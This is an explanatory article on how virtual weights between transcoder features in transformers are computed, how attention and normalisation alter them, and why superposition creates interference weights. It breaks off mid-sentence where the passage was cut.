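# Virtual weights between transformer features, and their correction by coactivation statistics

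## Features, transcoders and the weights between them

A transformer is the type of neural network behind today's large language models. Researchers learn units called features from a transformer's activations, and these often match concepts a person can name. A virtual weight is the fixed strength with which one feature acts on another in a later layer. Researchers compute virtual weights from trained parameters, without running the model on any text, and hope to use them to understand what the model does in general. But some of the largest virtual weights connect features that have no apparent relation. Several research groups therefore multiply virtual weights by coactivation statistics, which are averages over a dataset of how two features are active on the same token.

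This work belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to explain a network's outputs through the computation in its parts. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, a note in Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread, compares the field's most ambitious aim to reading a computer program. Source code describes what a program will do on any input. A network's weights seem to be the natural counterpart, since they too apply to every input, but in their raw form they connect units that are hard to name.

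### The residual stream and its crowded neurons

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, called its embedding. These vectors pass through a stack of layers, most of which contain an attention layer, whose heads move information between token positions, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which processes each position separately. Both parts add their outputs to the vector at each position instead of overwriting it. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running total the residual stream. At any depth, the stream equals the embedding plus the outputs of all earlier layers, and every later layer takes its input from it. After the last layer, the model multiplies the stream by a final matrix to get a score, or logit, for each possible next token.

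Because the stream is a sum, one can follow a single contribution through it. If an early layer writes to the stream through an output matrix $W_O^1$ and a later layer reads from it through an input matrix $W_I^2$, the product $W_I^2 W_O^1$ describes how strongly the later layer reads what the earlier one wrote, however many layers lie between them. Elhage and colleagues named such products virtual weights. The model does not store these products, since the two layers are connected only through the stream.

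Most individual neurons are poor units for computing virtual weights because they are polysemantic, which means that each responds to a mixture of unrelated concepts. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a model has to represent more concepts than it has neurons, so it spreads each concept over many neurons and the concepts overlap. The residual stream is even more crowded. Elhage and colleagues point out that an MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. Halfway through a 50-layer model, 100 times as many neurons as dimensions have already written to the stream, and the same number have yet to read from it.

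### Transcoders

Researchers have tried to undo superposition by learning a larger set of units, only a few of which are active at a time. The best-known tool is the sparse autoencoder, which reconstructs the activations at one point in the model as a sum of a few feature vectors. It describes what the model represents at that point, but not how an MLP turns one set of features into the next, because the features before and after the MLP are still connected through its many nonlinear neurons.

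A transcoder replaces that step. It is a wide, sparse network that learns to reproduce an MLP layer's output from the MLP layer's input. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, define it with two equations, in which $x$ is the MLP's input:

$$z = \text{ReLU}(W_{enc}\,x + b_{enc}), \qquad TC(x) = W_{dec}\,z + b_{dec}$$

Each feature has an encoder vector, a row of $W_{enc}$, which is the direction it reads from the stream. The inner product of this vector with $x$, plus a bias, gives the feature's pre-activation, and a ReLU sets negative values to zero to give its activation. Each feature also has a decoder vector, a column of $W_{dec}$, which is the direction it writes, scaled by the activation. Training minimises the squared error between the transcoder's output and the MLP's, plus a penalty on the activations that pushes most of them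 to zero.

Dunefsky and colleagues gave their transcoders 32 times as many features as the model has dimensions, which is 24,576 features per layer for GPT2-small (768 dimensions). In a test of interpretability on another model, Pythia-410M, a rater looked at the texts that most strongly activated 50 transcoder features and 50 sparse autoencoder features from the same layer, without knowing which type each feature was. The rater judged 41 of the transcoder features and 38 of the sparse autoencoder features interpretable. This small sample suggests parity more than an advantage for transcoders.

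Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, changed two things. First, they used a JumpReLU in place of the ReLU: the function outputs zero until the pre-activation passes a threshold and then outputs the full value. With a threshold of 4, a pre-activation of 3.9 gives an activation of 0 and one of 4.1 gives 4.1. Second, they let each feature write to more than one layer. A feature in their cross-layer transcoder reads the stream at a single layer $\ell'$ but has a separate decoder vector for the MLP output of that layer and of every later one, so that the reconstruction of layer $\ell$'s MLP output is

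$$\hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W_{dec}^{\ell' \to \ell}\, a^{\ell'}$$

where $a^{\ell'}$ holds the activations of the features that read at layer $\ell'$.

Cross-layer transcoders give shorter explanations than per-layer ones. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", per-layer transcoders produced a seven-step path made up entirely of Copenhagen features, each passing the same information to the next, while the cross-layer version reduced them all to features in layer 1. The largest transcoders had 10 million features for an 18-layer research model, with an average of 88 active per token, and 30 million for Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's commercial models, with an average of 235.

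A transcoder is only a substitute for the real MLP layers. When Ameisen and colleagues replaced the MLPs of the 18-layer model with their largest transcoder, it agreed with the original on the most likely next token for about half of the test prompts, which excluded those on which the original was very confident. Even if the outputs matched, the substitute might compute them differently. The LessWrong post *Cross-Layer Transcoders Are Incentivized to Learn Unfaithful Circuits* argues that the sparsity penalty rewards cross-layer transcoders for leaving out features in the middle layers, though its evidence so far consists of a few cases. It is also unclear how new the transcoder's units are. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) examines a prompt on which a model predicts "red" and finds two transcoder features whose decoder vectors can be rebuilt from just four of the model's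 own neurons. This need not count against the features, since a combination of polysemantic neurons can pick out one clean concept. But a virtual weight between features describes the transcoder, and it applies to the model only to the extent that the two compute things in the same way.

### The virtual weight as an inner product

The formula follows from the sum structure of the stream, and Dunefsky and colleagues derive it in a few steps. Take a target feature $j$ with encoder vector $e_j$. Its pre-activation is $e_j \cdot x$ plus a bias, where $x$ is the residual stream at the target's layer. Since $x$ is a sum of earlier outputs, the inner product splits into one term for each of them. The term for an earlier MLP layer is $e_j \cdot \text{MLP}(x')$, with $x'$ the input to that layer. If the transcoder for the layer approximates it well, one can put the transcoder's output in its place,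 which is a sum of decoder vectors $d_i$ scaled by activations $a_i$, plus a constant bias. Leaving the constant aside,

$$e_j \cdot \sum_i a_i\, d_i = \sum_i a_i\,(d_i \cdot e_j)$$

Source feature $i$ therefore contributes $a_i V_{ij}$ to the target's pre-activation, with

$$V_{ij} = d_i \cdot e_j$$

This inner product is the virtual weight. It is large and positive when the source writes in the direction that the target reads, near zero when the two directions are at right angles, and negative when they oppose each other. The derivation also leaves out normalisation, which rescales the stream before each layer reads it. Dunefsky and colleagues approximate this rescaling by a constant factor.

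In a two-dimensional residual stream, a source feature with decoder vector $(3, 1)$ and a target feature with encoder vector $(2, -1)$ have a virtual weight of $3 \times 2 + 1 \times (-1) = 5$. The source adds 10 to the target's pre-activation on a token where its activation is 2, adds 2.5 where its activation is 0.5, and adds nothing where it is inactive. Whether the target becomes active also depends on everything else in the stream. If the other contributions total $-7$ when the source's activation is 2, the target's pre-activation is 3, and a target with a JumpReLU threshold of 4 stays at zero despite the strong positive connection.

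For a cross-layer transcoder, the source may write to the stream several times before the target reads it, so the decoder vectors have to be added up first. Ameisen and colleagues define

$$V_{ij} = \Big\langle \sum_{\ell_i \le \ell < \ell_j} d_i^{\,\ell},\; e_j \Big\rangle$$

where $\ell_i$ and $\ell_j$ are the layers at which source and target read, and $d_i^{\,\ell}$ is the decoder vector with which the source writes to layer $\ell$. Suppose that the source above sits in layer 1 and the target in layer 3, and that the source writes $(3, 1)$ to layer 1, $(-1, 2)$ to layer 2 and $(4, 0)$ to layer 3. The last vector drops out, because the target reads the stream before layer 3's MLP output arrives. The other two sum to $(2, 3)$, and the virtual weight is $2 \times 2 + 3 \times (-1) = 1$. The source's write to layer 2 has cancelled most of what its write to layer 1 contributed, and anyone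 who looked at the first decoder vector alone would have read a weight of 5.

The same formula works outside language. In *"World Knowledge" in the Weights*, Chen, Li and Peng (2026) apply it to vision transformers, whose features stand for things like textures, wheels and school buses.

The one-layer model in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* has a 256-dimensional residual stream and 2.9 million parameters. With an explicit connection between every pair of units (features, tokens, positions and logits), it has about 331 million virtual weights. The largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku has 30 million features, which form hundreds of trillions of pairs.

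### One prompt or every prompt

A researcher who wants to know how features interact can ask for two different things. One is an account of a single output: why did the model continue this prompt with this token? An attribution graph answers that question. Its nodes are the prompt's token embeddings, the features active on the prompt, the candidate output tokens, and error terms for whatever the transcoder failed to reconstruct. Each edge stands for a direct effect, in the sense that *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) spells out: the effect of the source on the target's value that no other node mediates. In the graphs of Ameisen and colleagues the edge from source $i$ to target $j$ has the value

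$$A_{i \to j} = a_i\, w_{i \to j}$$

Here $w_{i \to j}$ is the rate at which the target's pre-activation changes with the source's activation, with attention patterns and normalisation denominators frozen at their values on that prompt. Freezing them makes the direct interactions linear, so the edges into a feature add up to its pre-activation.

In one example, the 18-layer research model completes the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". In the graph, features for the words "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" lead to features that promote the first letter of each word, and these lead to features that promote "DAG" as a whole. The full graph for even a short prompt can have millions of edges. Pruning typically removes nine in ten nodes and reduces the explained behaviour by about a fifth.

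A researcher may also want a global description, one that holds on all inputs. The obvious candidate is the virtual weight $V_{ij}$, which comes from the parameters but covers only part of $w_{i \to j}$. A source can reach a target directly through the residual stream at one token position (a residual-direct path), or through one or more attention heads with no other feature in between (an attention-direct path). $V_{ij}$ describes only the residual-direct path, while $w_{i \to j}$ adds up both kinds of path and differs from prompt to prompt because attention and normalisation do. The literature does not always distinguish the two. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026), for example, uses "virtual weight" for the prompt-specific derivative $w_{i \to j}$.

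Dunefsky and colleagues use an example to explain why describing single prompts is not enough. An experiment on one input might show that a feature for Polish surnames helps to activate some later feature. We still wouldn't know whether a feature for English surnames would activate it too, or whether there are inputs on which the Polish surname feature is active and the later one is not. Averaging over many inputs gives a more general picture, but it obscures what mattered on any particular one.

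With sparse autoencoders there is no easy way out. The standard attribution there multiplies the earlier feature's activation by the derivative of the later feature with respect to it, and both factors change with the input, because the derivative runs through the MLP. A transcoder bridges the MLP, and the attribution along the residual-direct path falls into two factors:

$$\underbrace{a_i}_{\text{input-dependent}} \times \underbrace{(d_i \cdot e_j)}_{\text{input-invariant}}$$

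This split made global reading look possible. Only the source's activation varies with the text, and it is easy to measure, while the rest is a constant that needs computing only once. Sorting a feature's incoming virtual weights and looking at the top of the list therefore seems enough to find what can drive the feature on any text.

In early work, Dunefsky and colleagues multiplied the encoder vector of one early feature in GPT2-small by the embeddings of all tokens in the vocabulary. The highest-scoring tokens included "owsky", "chenko" and "kowski", so the feature's subject could be identified without any example text. They then tried to work out what randomly chosen features in the model's ninth layer respond to, without seeing the text of any prompt. For one feature, tracing the weights back led to semicolons, years, an opening bracket and surnames, and the team guessed that it marks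 semicolons inside academic citations. The examples that activated it most, such as "(Poeck, 1969; Rinn, 1984)", supported the guess. This is a good result for the method, but not purely a test of the weights, since the team also used the features' activations on the hidden prompts to decide which connections to follow.

Later results are more mixed. Golimblevskaia, Jain and colleagues (2025) observe in *Circuit Insights* that many strong weight-based connections reappear in attribution graphs on relevant inputs, but that some do not hold from one context to the next. They warn that weights alone can mislead where a feature depends on context. The one-layer model in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* contains both kinds of connection. A feature for Chinese text has its largest virtual weights to the East Asian full stop and to the bytes that begin Chinese characters,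 as expected. The token "IN" has its largest direct weight to "utions", which never follows it in the training text. Both weights come from the same kind of inner product, so the calculation alone does not show which of them describes what the model does.

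## How attention and normalisation change a connection between contexts

Two features with a strong virtual weight between them can be strongly connected in one context and only weakly in another, because the full connection $w_{i \to j}$ also depends on numbers that the model recomputes for every prompt, mostly in its attention layers. Normalisation layers can rescale the whole connection too.

### Three kinds of path

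Ameisen and colleagues describe residual-direct, attention-direct and indirect paths from a source feature to a target feature. The first two together make up an edge in an attribution graph. An indirect path runs through at least one other feature, which the source helps activate and which then acts on the target.

Indirect influence appears in the graph as a chain of edges, which breaks wherever a feature in the middle is inactive. Suppose a source adds 3 to the pre-activation of a middle feature with a JumpReLU threshold of 4. If the rest of the stream adds 2, the middle feature has an activation of 5 and affects the target. If the rest adds nothing, the middle feature stays at zero and the source has no influence along this chain. The direct paths contain no thresholds, but they also change with context.

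### The full connection as a sum over paths

An attention head selects the tokens to copy from and transforms what it copies, and Elhage and colleagues show that these two operations are separate. At position $t$, the output of head $h$ is

$$\text{out}^h_t = \sum_{s \le t} \alpha^h_{s \to t}\, W_{OV}^h\, x_s$$

where $x_s$ is the residual stream at position $s$. The output-value matrix $W_{OV}^h$ determines what the head copies and stays fixed after training. The attention weight $\alpha^h_{s \to t}$ determines how much it copies from position $s$. The model computes a score for each earlier position and for the current one, and a softmax turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1.

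Once a researcher freezes the attention weights at their values on a prompt, only matrix multiplications remain between one feature and the next. At each layer, information can stay in the stream, which amounts to multiplying it by the identity matrix $I$, or pass through one of the heads. A path is a sequence of such steps. Ameisen and colleagues use the Jacobian, the matrix that describes how a small change in the stream at the source's layer and position changes the stream at the target's. They expand it into a sum over all paths $p$:

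$$J = \sum_p \pi_p, \qquad \pi_p = \pi_{p,L} \cdots \pi_{p,2}\, \pi_{p,1}, \qquad \pi_{p,k} = I \ \text{ or } \ \alpha^h_{s \to t}\, W_{OV}^h$$

Here $L$ is the number of layers crossed. For a source that writes to the stream once, the full connection is $w_{i \to j} = e_j^\top J\, d_i$. A cross-layer source has one such term for each layer it writes to before the target reads. If every step of a path is the identity, the path contributes $e_j \cdot d_i$, which is the virtual weight.

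In a model with 12 heads per layer, a path can pass through any one of the heads or skip them all, which gives 13 options at each layer. A connection across 6 layers therefore consists of $13^6$, or about 4.8 million, paths, even if they all stay at one token position. Only one of these is the residual-direct path. Between two positions ten tokens apart, the distance can also be split among the heads in many ways, so there are about 10.6 billion paths, and none of them is residual-direct.

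Many of these paths probably matter little. If a path passes through three heads with attention weights of 0.1, those weights scale it by 0.001, although large output-value matrices can partly offset this. Elhage and colleagues tested the importance of longer paths in a two-layer model without MLPs. They recorded the attention patterns, then ran the model several times with these patterns fixed, using head outputs saved from earlier runs to limit how many heads a path could pass through. Paths through two heads had only a small effect on the loss. They suspect that such paths matter more in larger models, because the number of two-head combinations grows with the square of the number of layers.

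Ameisen and colleagues add up all the paths at once, without listing them, by running one backward pass through the frozen model from the target's encoder vector. The computation needed for a whole graph grows only linearly with the number of active features. But this method gives a single number per edge, from which researchers can't tell which heads were responsible.

### How attention can reverse a connection

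The simplest case has one attention layer between source and target, one relevant head, and both features at the same position. The source then contributes

$$a_i\,\big(V_{ij} + \alpha^h\, V^h_{ij}\big), \qquad V^h_{ij} = e_j^\top W_{OV}^h\, d_i$$

to the target's pre-activation, where $\alpha^h$ is the weight that the head gives to its own position. The output-value weight $V^h_{ij}$ is just as fixed as the virtual weight. Suppose that the source has an activation of 2, the virtual weight is 0.5 and the output-value weight is $-1.5$.

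| Self-attention | Residual-direct part | Attention-direct part | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | +1.0 | −0.3 | +0.7 |
| 0.6 | +1.0 | −1.8 | −0.8 |

The source excites the target in one context and inhibits it in the other, with the same activation and weights. The sign changes where the self-attention crosses one third. Other tokens alone can cause this, because the softmax normalises over all positions. If the current position has an exponentiated score of 3 and the earlier positions have a total of 2, the self-attention is $3/5 = 0.6$. With a longer text before it, the earlier positions might have a total of 27, and the self-attention falls to $3/30 = 0.1$ though nothing has changed at the current position. If the source is active only on an earlier token, the residual-direct part disappears. With an attention weight of 0.6 on that token, the source contributes $-1.8$, and the positive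 virtual weight does not affect the result.

Output-value weights are fixed, so a researcher could compute them for every head and add them to the global description. Dunefsky and colleagues take a similar approach, multiplying a target's encoder vector by the transpose of a head's output-value matrix and treating the result as a new encoder vector. Its inner products with the token embeddings show which tokens would activate the target most if the head attended to them. Ameisen and colleagues doubt that such lists are enough. A researcher would still need to know where each head attends and why, and a list with one entry per head omits paths through several heads.

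### What normalisation leaves in the connection

Most transformers normalise the stream each time a layer reads from it. In the common version, layer normalisation, the model subtracts the mean of the vector's entries, divides by their standard deviation $\sigma(x)$, multiplies each entry by a learned gain $g$ and adds a learned bias $b$:

$$\text{LN}(x) = g \odot \frac{x - \bar{x}}{\sigma(x)} + b$$

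The symbol $\odot$ stands for multiplication entry by entry. Elhage and colleagues point out that everything here except the division is a fixed operation, which one can fold into the weights of the layer that reads the result. For an encoder vector $e_j$ that reads the normalised stream, this gives

$$e_j \cdot \text{LN}(x) = \frac{\tilde{e}_j \cdot x}{\sigma(x)} + e_j \cdot b$$

The folded vector $\tilde{e}_j$ is $e_j$ multiplied by the gains, with the mean of the result subtracted from each entry. Folding can change a virtual weight substantially. For example, with a decoder vector $(3, 1, 0)$, an encoder vector $(2, -1, 2)$ and gains of 1, the unfolded inner product is 5. The encoder vector has a mean of 1, so the folded version is $(1, -2, 1)$ and the virtual weight is $3 - 2 = 1$. The other 4 came from a part of the source's output that mean-centring removes.

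The denominator $\sigma(x)$ can't be folded into the weights because it depends on the whole residual stream at that position. Batch normalisation would avoid this problem, since it uses fixed estimates of the mean and variance after training. Elhage and colleagues suggest that training transformers with batch normalisation might be worthwhile for this reason.

Whether the denominator affects the residual-direct path depends on where the transcoder reads. Dunefsky and colleagues trained theirs on the MLP's input after layer normalisation, so a source contributes $a_i \tilde{V}_{ij} / \sigma(x)$, with $\tilde{V}_{ij} = d_i \cdot \tilde{e}_j$. They split the attribution into an activation that depends on the input and a weight that does not, but this leaves out the factor $1/\sigma(x)$, which also depends on the input. They approximate this factor with a constant, which they estimate by comparing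 the length of the activation vector before and after normalisation.

Ameisen and colleagues define the encoder of their cross-layer transcoder on the residual stream, with no normalisation in the formula, so no denominator rescales the residual-direct path. They describe the residual-direct influence as the source's activation times a weight that is the same on all inputs. The input to each attention head is still normalised, so denominators remain on the attention-direct paths. In the example above, a denominator of 3 at the head's input would shrink the contribution of $-1.8$ to $-0.6$ and make the total positive again, at $+0.4$.

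Reading the stream before normalisation also makes it harder for the transcoder to approximate the MLP. The real MLP reads the normalised stream, so doubling every entry of the stream would hardly change its output, but it would double the inner product between the stream and an encoder vector. The transcoder has to learn to compensate for this, and any failure to do so becomes part of its approximation error.

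For encoders that read after normalisation, a simple rule limits the damage. All inputs to a target on one token share the same denominator, so dividing by it leaves their ranking unchanged. Comparisons across tokens can come out wrong, as they do for a target with a threshold of 4 and two sources, A and B:

| | Token 1 | Token 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A before division | 6 | 8 |
| B before division | 4 | 6 |
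| Denominator | 2 | 4 |
| A after division | 3 | 2 |
| B after division | 2 | 1.5 |
| Target's pre-activation | 5 (active) | 3.5 (inactive) |

A is ahead of B on both tokens. But A does not act more strongly on token 2, and the target is not more likely to be active there, even though the activations and virtual weights alone would imply both.

Virtual weights are also hard to compare across layers, because in many models the length of the residual stream vector grows exponentially from layer to layer. Ameisen and colleagues see this in their 18-layer model and cite Heimersheim and Turner, who found it in the GPT-2, OPT and Pythia families. Heimersheim and Turner conjecture that the growth makes room for new information, because larger writes by later layers increase the normalisation denominator and so shrink the contribution of earlier writes. Because of this growth, when both encoders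 read after normalisation, a source has less effect on a target in a late layer than on one in an early layer with the same virtual weight.

Freezing the denominator, as attribution graphs do, correctly accounts for what each source contributed on a prompt. It predicts the effect of changing a source less reliably, because the source is part of the stream and changing it also changes the denominator. Suppose for simplicity that the denominator is the length of the stream, that the source adds $(4, 0)$ and that everything else adds $(0, 3)$. The length is 5, and a target that reads the first coordinate receives $4/5 = 0.8$. If the source's activation doubles, the predicted value with a frozen denominator is 1.6, but the true value is $8/\sqrt{73}$, or about 0.94. Removing the source would also strengthen every other input, since the denominator would fall from 5 to 3. In a real stream with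 hundreds of dimensions and many active features, a single source usually has a much smaller share of the length, so the error should be smaller.

Freezing the denominators may still matter for larger changes. Ameisen and colleagues applied the same perturbations to the original model and to a version built from the transcoder for a single prompt, with reconstruction errors added back and the denominators frozen. Attention patterns stayed fixed in both. One layer later, the resulting changes in the two models had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalised squared error of about 0.4. After several layers, the changes differed greatly in size, even where their directions were still clearly correlated. The team suspects that freezing the denominators is one reason, but did not isolate its effect.

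### The "Aunt Sally" prompt

Using the attention weights from a prompt gives the right total for that prompt, but it does not explain those attention weights. Ameisen and colleagues illustrate the problem with the text "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", which Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "Sally".

Elhage and colleagues had worked out in small models how transformers make such completions. A head in an early layer copies information about each token to the next position, so the position of "Sally" also records that "Aunt" came before it. At the second "Aunt", a head in a later layer, which they call an induction head, attends to the position after the earlier "Aunt" and copies "Sally" from it. Induction heads also work on repeated sequences of random tokens, where knowledge of language can't help.

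The attribution graph for Claude 3.5 Haiku contains none of this. It has strong edges from "Sally" features on the earlier token to the output "Sally" and to features that promote it. A reader learns that the model produced "Sally" because "Sally" appeared earlier in the text. Ameisen and colleagues concede that this might be a step backwards, since earlier methods could explain the case.

Virtual weights would not help here, because the two occurrences of "Aunt" matter by making a head attend to "Sally", and weights from sources to targets don't capture influence on attention. The same limitation may explain why, oddly, the word "National" has hardly any influence on the output in the graph for "The National Digital Analytics Group (N". Ameisen and colleagues hypothesise that the word acts mainly by changing where heads attend.

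Intervention experiments can easily miss the problem. If a researcher suppresses a source while keeping attention patterns frozen, the effect on a directly connected target follows almost automatically from the linear connection already in the graph. Ameisen and colleagues therefore regard only the effects further downstream as a real test of the graph.

### The newline feature

Holding attention fixed hides the cause of the "Sally" completion, but the copying edge is real. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* reports a case in a one-layer model where the largest direct weights suggest the wrong explanation. One transcoder feature is strongly active only on newline tokens, and its strongest activations all occur in blocks of repeated declarations, which are common in Java, TypeScript and C#. Even so, its weight from the newline token is far down among the weak positive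 weights. The largest positive weights come from token positions, as though the feature responded to particular places in the text.

Position information also reaches the feature through attention, and this input almost cancels the direct one. The note compares the two at every position of 271 texts (the 31 with the feature's largest activations, 120 others in which it was active and 120 random ones). When the direct position input rose by one unit, the attention input fell by 0.993 units on average ($r^2 = 0.912$ for the linear fit). The remainder never exceeded about 30% of the input that the feature needs to become active. The model has no normalisation layers, so attention alone accounts for the result.

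Attention to tokens such as "public" and ");" supplies most of the input that activates the feature. Newlines and other whitespace tokens receive similar amounts of this input, but the direct weights from the other whitespace tokens are strongly negative, so those tokens would need far more attention input to activate the feature. The direct path therefore mainly suppresses the feature, which a list of the largest positive weights would not show. The position weights are calculated correctly, since the model does add these inputs on every token, but they are misleading because the attention path cancels almost all of them.

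### Attributing attention to pairs of features

In July 2025, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, extended attribution graphs to explain where heads attend. They start from the attention score before the softmax. A head computes the score from the stream at the position that receives information (the query side) and the stream at the position that supplies it (the key side). The score is linear in each of these when the other is held fixed, so if both streams are sums of features, the score is a sum over pairs of features:

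$$x_t^\top W_{QK}\, x_s = \sum_m \sum_n a_m\, a_n\, \big(v_m^\top W_{QK}\, v_n\big) + \text{bias and error terms}$$

Here $m$ runs over the features active at the query position and $n$ over those active at the key position, $v_m$ and $v_n$ are their directions in the stream, and $W_{QK}$ is a fixed matrix for the head. If a normalisation layer comes before the head, the method first replaces it with a linear approximation. If a query feature has activation 2, a key feature has activation 3, and their pair weight is 0.5, the pair adds $2 \times 3 \times 0.5 = 3$ to the score. A researcher can then sort the pairs by size and read the largest ones, but with 100 active features on each side, a single score has 10,000 pairs.

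The researcher also needs to know which heads carried a given edge. With transcoder features several layers apart, this means going through the millions of paths counted above. Kamath and colleagues avoid the problem by placing features at every layer, so that no edge can pass through more than one head in a row. They considered three ways to do this, and two of them (replacing attention layers with a type of transcoder, and training sparse autoencoders on attention outputs) let errors build up in the stream. They chose sparse autoencoders on the residual stream at each layer. The share of an edge from source $i$ to target $j$ that head $h$ carries is then

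$$a_i\, a_j\, \big(v_j^\top W_{OV}^h\, v_i\big)\, \alpha^h_{s \to t}$$

This choice is a drawback for anyone interested in global weights because these autoencoders, unlike transcoders, do not bridge the MLP. Kamath and colleagues acknowledge that their attributions through MLPs are no longer linear and may hold only for the prompt being studied.

On the "Aunt Sally" prompt, the method recovers most of the missing explanation. The heads that copy "Sally" respond to name tokens, especially names of aunts and uncles. Earlier heads bring the information about "Aunt" to the position of "Sally", mainly because first-name features on the query side pair with features for titles such as "Aunt" or "Mr." on the key side. To test this, Kamath and colleagues removed the "name of aunt or uncle" features from the key side of only the heads that contributed most to the copying, between 3% and 10% of all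 heads. The model then predicted generic names for aunts instead of "Sally".

That test is much stronger than a direct intervention under frozen attention, because the attention patterns were free to change and the output changed as predicted. Kamath and colleagues had to intervene on many heads, which suggests that other heads take over when some stop attending. When they froze the patterns of the remaining heads, they got the same effect by intervening on fewer than half as many.

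A connection can also depend heavily on the head that carries it. Claude 3.5 Haiku answers "Yes" when asked whether a banana is yellow and "No" when asked whether it is red. In both cases, features on the word "banana" provide strong input to the features behind the answer. The different answers come from the heads that carry these inputs, not from differences between the inputs. Concordance heads attend more to "banana" when it is paired with "yellow" and less when it is paired with "red". Discordance heads do the reverse. Strengthening a "red" feature and weakening a "yellow" one on the query side of these heads was enough to turn "Yes" into "No".

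The same heads seem to check whether $18 + 5 = 23$. The two kinds of head also differ in their weights alone, since the weights between pairs of features through $W_{QK}$ tend to be positive for concordance heads and negative for discordance heads. This suggests that a global description could include some of what determines attention, as weights between features on a head's query side and features on its key side. Kamath and colleagues do not develop such a description. They warn that their names for heads describe what the heads do on the prompts they studied, and that the same heads probably do other things on other prompts.

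The explanations are incomplete even for single prompts. In a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, the method shows that heads attend to the right option because "correct answer" features are active there. It does not fully show how the model computed those features, because error terms obscure the inputs from other tokens. Position also complicates the analysis, because many models use rotary embeddings, which change the query and key transformations according to the tokens' positions. Part of the attention score therefore comes from information outside the residual stream. Kamath and colleagues left position out of their analysis of the "Aunt Sally" prompt, though they expect it to matter when a text mentions several names with titles.

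The method also explains attention scores, not the attention weights that result from them. Suppose 20 tokens have equal scores, so each gets 5% of the attention. If a pair of features then adds 3 to one token's score, its share rises to about 51%. If another token also gains 3, the first token's share is only about 35%, although its attribution is the same. To explain why a head attended to one token, a researcher may therefore have to explain why it did not attend to the others. The pair attributions for those other tokens are available, including the negative ones, but Kamath and colleagues still have to pick out the ones that matter by hand.

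## How a shared residual stream creates connections that are never used

Some large virtual weights would mislead a reader even in a model without attention or normalisation. Ameisen and colleagues listed the largest virtual weights of a feature in their 18-layer model that promotes the names of games. Many of the connected features had no clear relation to games. This happens because millions of features write to and read from the same limited number of dimensions in the residual stream, so almost every pair has some connection, including pairs that are never active together.

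### Five features in two dimensions

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, trained small networks to squeeze $n$ feature values into a vector with only $m$ dimensions and then recover them:

$$h = Wx, \qquad x' = \text{ReLU}(W^\top h + b) = \text{ReLU}(W^\top W x + b)$$

Each column of $W$ is the direction in which the network stores one feature. In the training data, each feature is usually zero and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1.

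The earlier work was about how a network arranges its features. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, treat the same network as a simple circuit in which each feature should pass only to its own output, so the intended weights form the identity matrix. The actual weights between features are the entries of $U = W^\top W$. They correspond to virtual weights because the network stores only $W$.

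With five equally important features, each active on 5% of inputs, and two dimensions, training arranges the features as a regular pentagon. If the five vectors have length 1, neighbours are 72° apart and all other pairs are 144° apart. The cosines of these angles are 0.309 and −0.809, so

$$U = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.309 & -0.809 & -0.809 & 0.309 \\ 0.309 & 1 & 0.309 & -0.809 & -0.809 \\ -0.809 & 0.309 & 1 & 0.309 & -0.809 \\ -0.809 & -0.809 & 0.309 & 1 & 0.309 \\ 0.309 & -0.809 & -0.809 & 0.309 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

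The diagonal is correct. The other 20 entries should all be 0, and none of them is.

No other arrangement of unit vectors would get rid of these entries. The squared entries of $U$ add up to the sum of its squared eigenvalues. At most $m$ eigenvalues are non-zero, and together they add up to $n$. The sum of their squares is smallest when they are all equal, which gives

$$\sum_{i,j} U_{ij}^2 \;\ge\; \frac{n^2}{m}$$

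For five features in two dimensions, the squares of all the entries must add up to at least 12.5. The diagonal accounts for 5 of this, so the squares of the unwanted entries must add up to at least 7.5, which is exactly their total in the pentagon. A network can redistribute the unwanted weights, but it can't bring this total below 7.5. For example, rotating feature 1 until its weight to feature 2 is 0 raises its weight to feature 5 from 0.309 to 0.588.

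When a network stores features in overlapping directions, the weights between those features can't be set independently. Olah and colleagues call this weight superposition. The same applies to transcoders. In Dunefsky and colleagues' GPT2-small transcoders, each layer has 24,576 features, so there are about 604 million virtual weights between a pair of layers. These are all computed from two matrices with about 38 million entries in total, or one entry for every 16 virtual weights.

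Better features would not solve this problem. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* points out that even a perfect set of features would have to pass through the narrow residual stream.

### Why the overlaps survive training

Overlaps cause little error when features are rarely active. Suppose only feature 1 of the pentagon is active, with a value of 1, and the bias is 0. The five outputs before the ReLU are 1, 0.309, −0.809, −0.809 and 0.309. The ReLU removes the negative values, which leaves two false activations of 0.309. A slightly negative bias reduces these too, though it also lowers the correct output. Trained networks compensate with slightly longer feature vectors, which is why the pentagons Elhage and colleagues found did not lie exactly on the unit circle. Without the ReLU, storing more features than there are dimensions is never beneficial, and the network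 keeps only the most important ones.

Larger errors occur when two features are active at once. If features 1 and 3 both have a value of 1, each receives $1 - 0.809 = 0.191$ instead. But when each feature is active on 5% of inputs, independently of the others, only about 2% of inputs have two or more active features. About 20% have exactly one and the rest have none. The network can therefore represent three extra features, with large errors on a few inputs.

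Features in a language model are not independent, so some overlaps do even less harm. Olah and colleagues trained a toy model on two groups of 100 features. Each input activated two random features from one group and none from the other. The weights between the groups varied more than the weights within them, and some were very large and negative. This makes sense because a negative weight only does damage if both features should be active. If the two features never occur together, the ReLU sets the negative value to zero, which is the correct output for the inactive feature.

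### Two definitions of an interference weight

So far "unwanted" has meant "different from the identity matrix", but nobody knows the intended weights of a language model. Olah and colleagues propose two definitions of interference that could, in principle, apply to any model. One compares the observed weight with an ideal weight:

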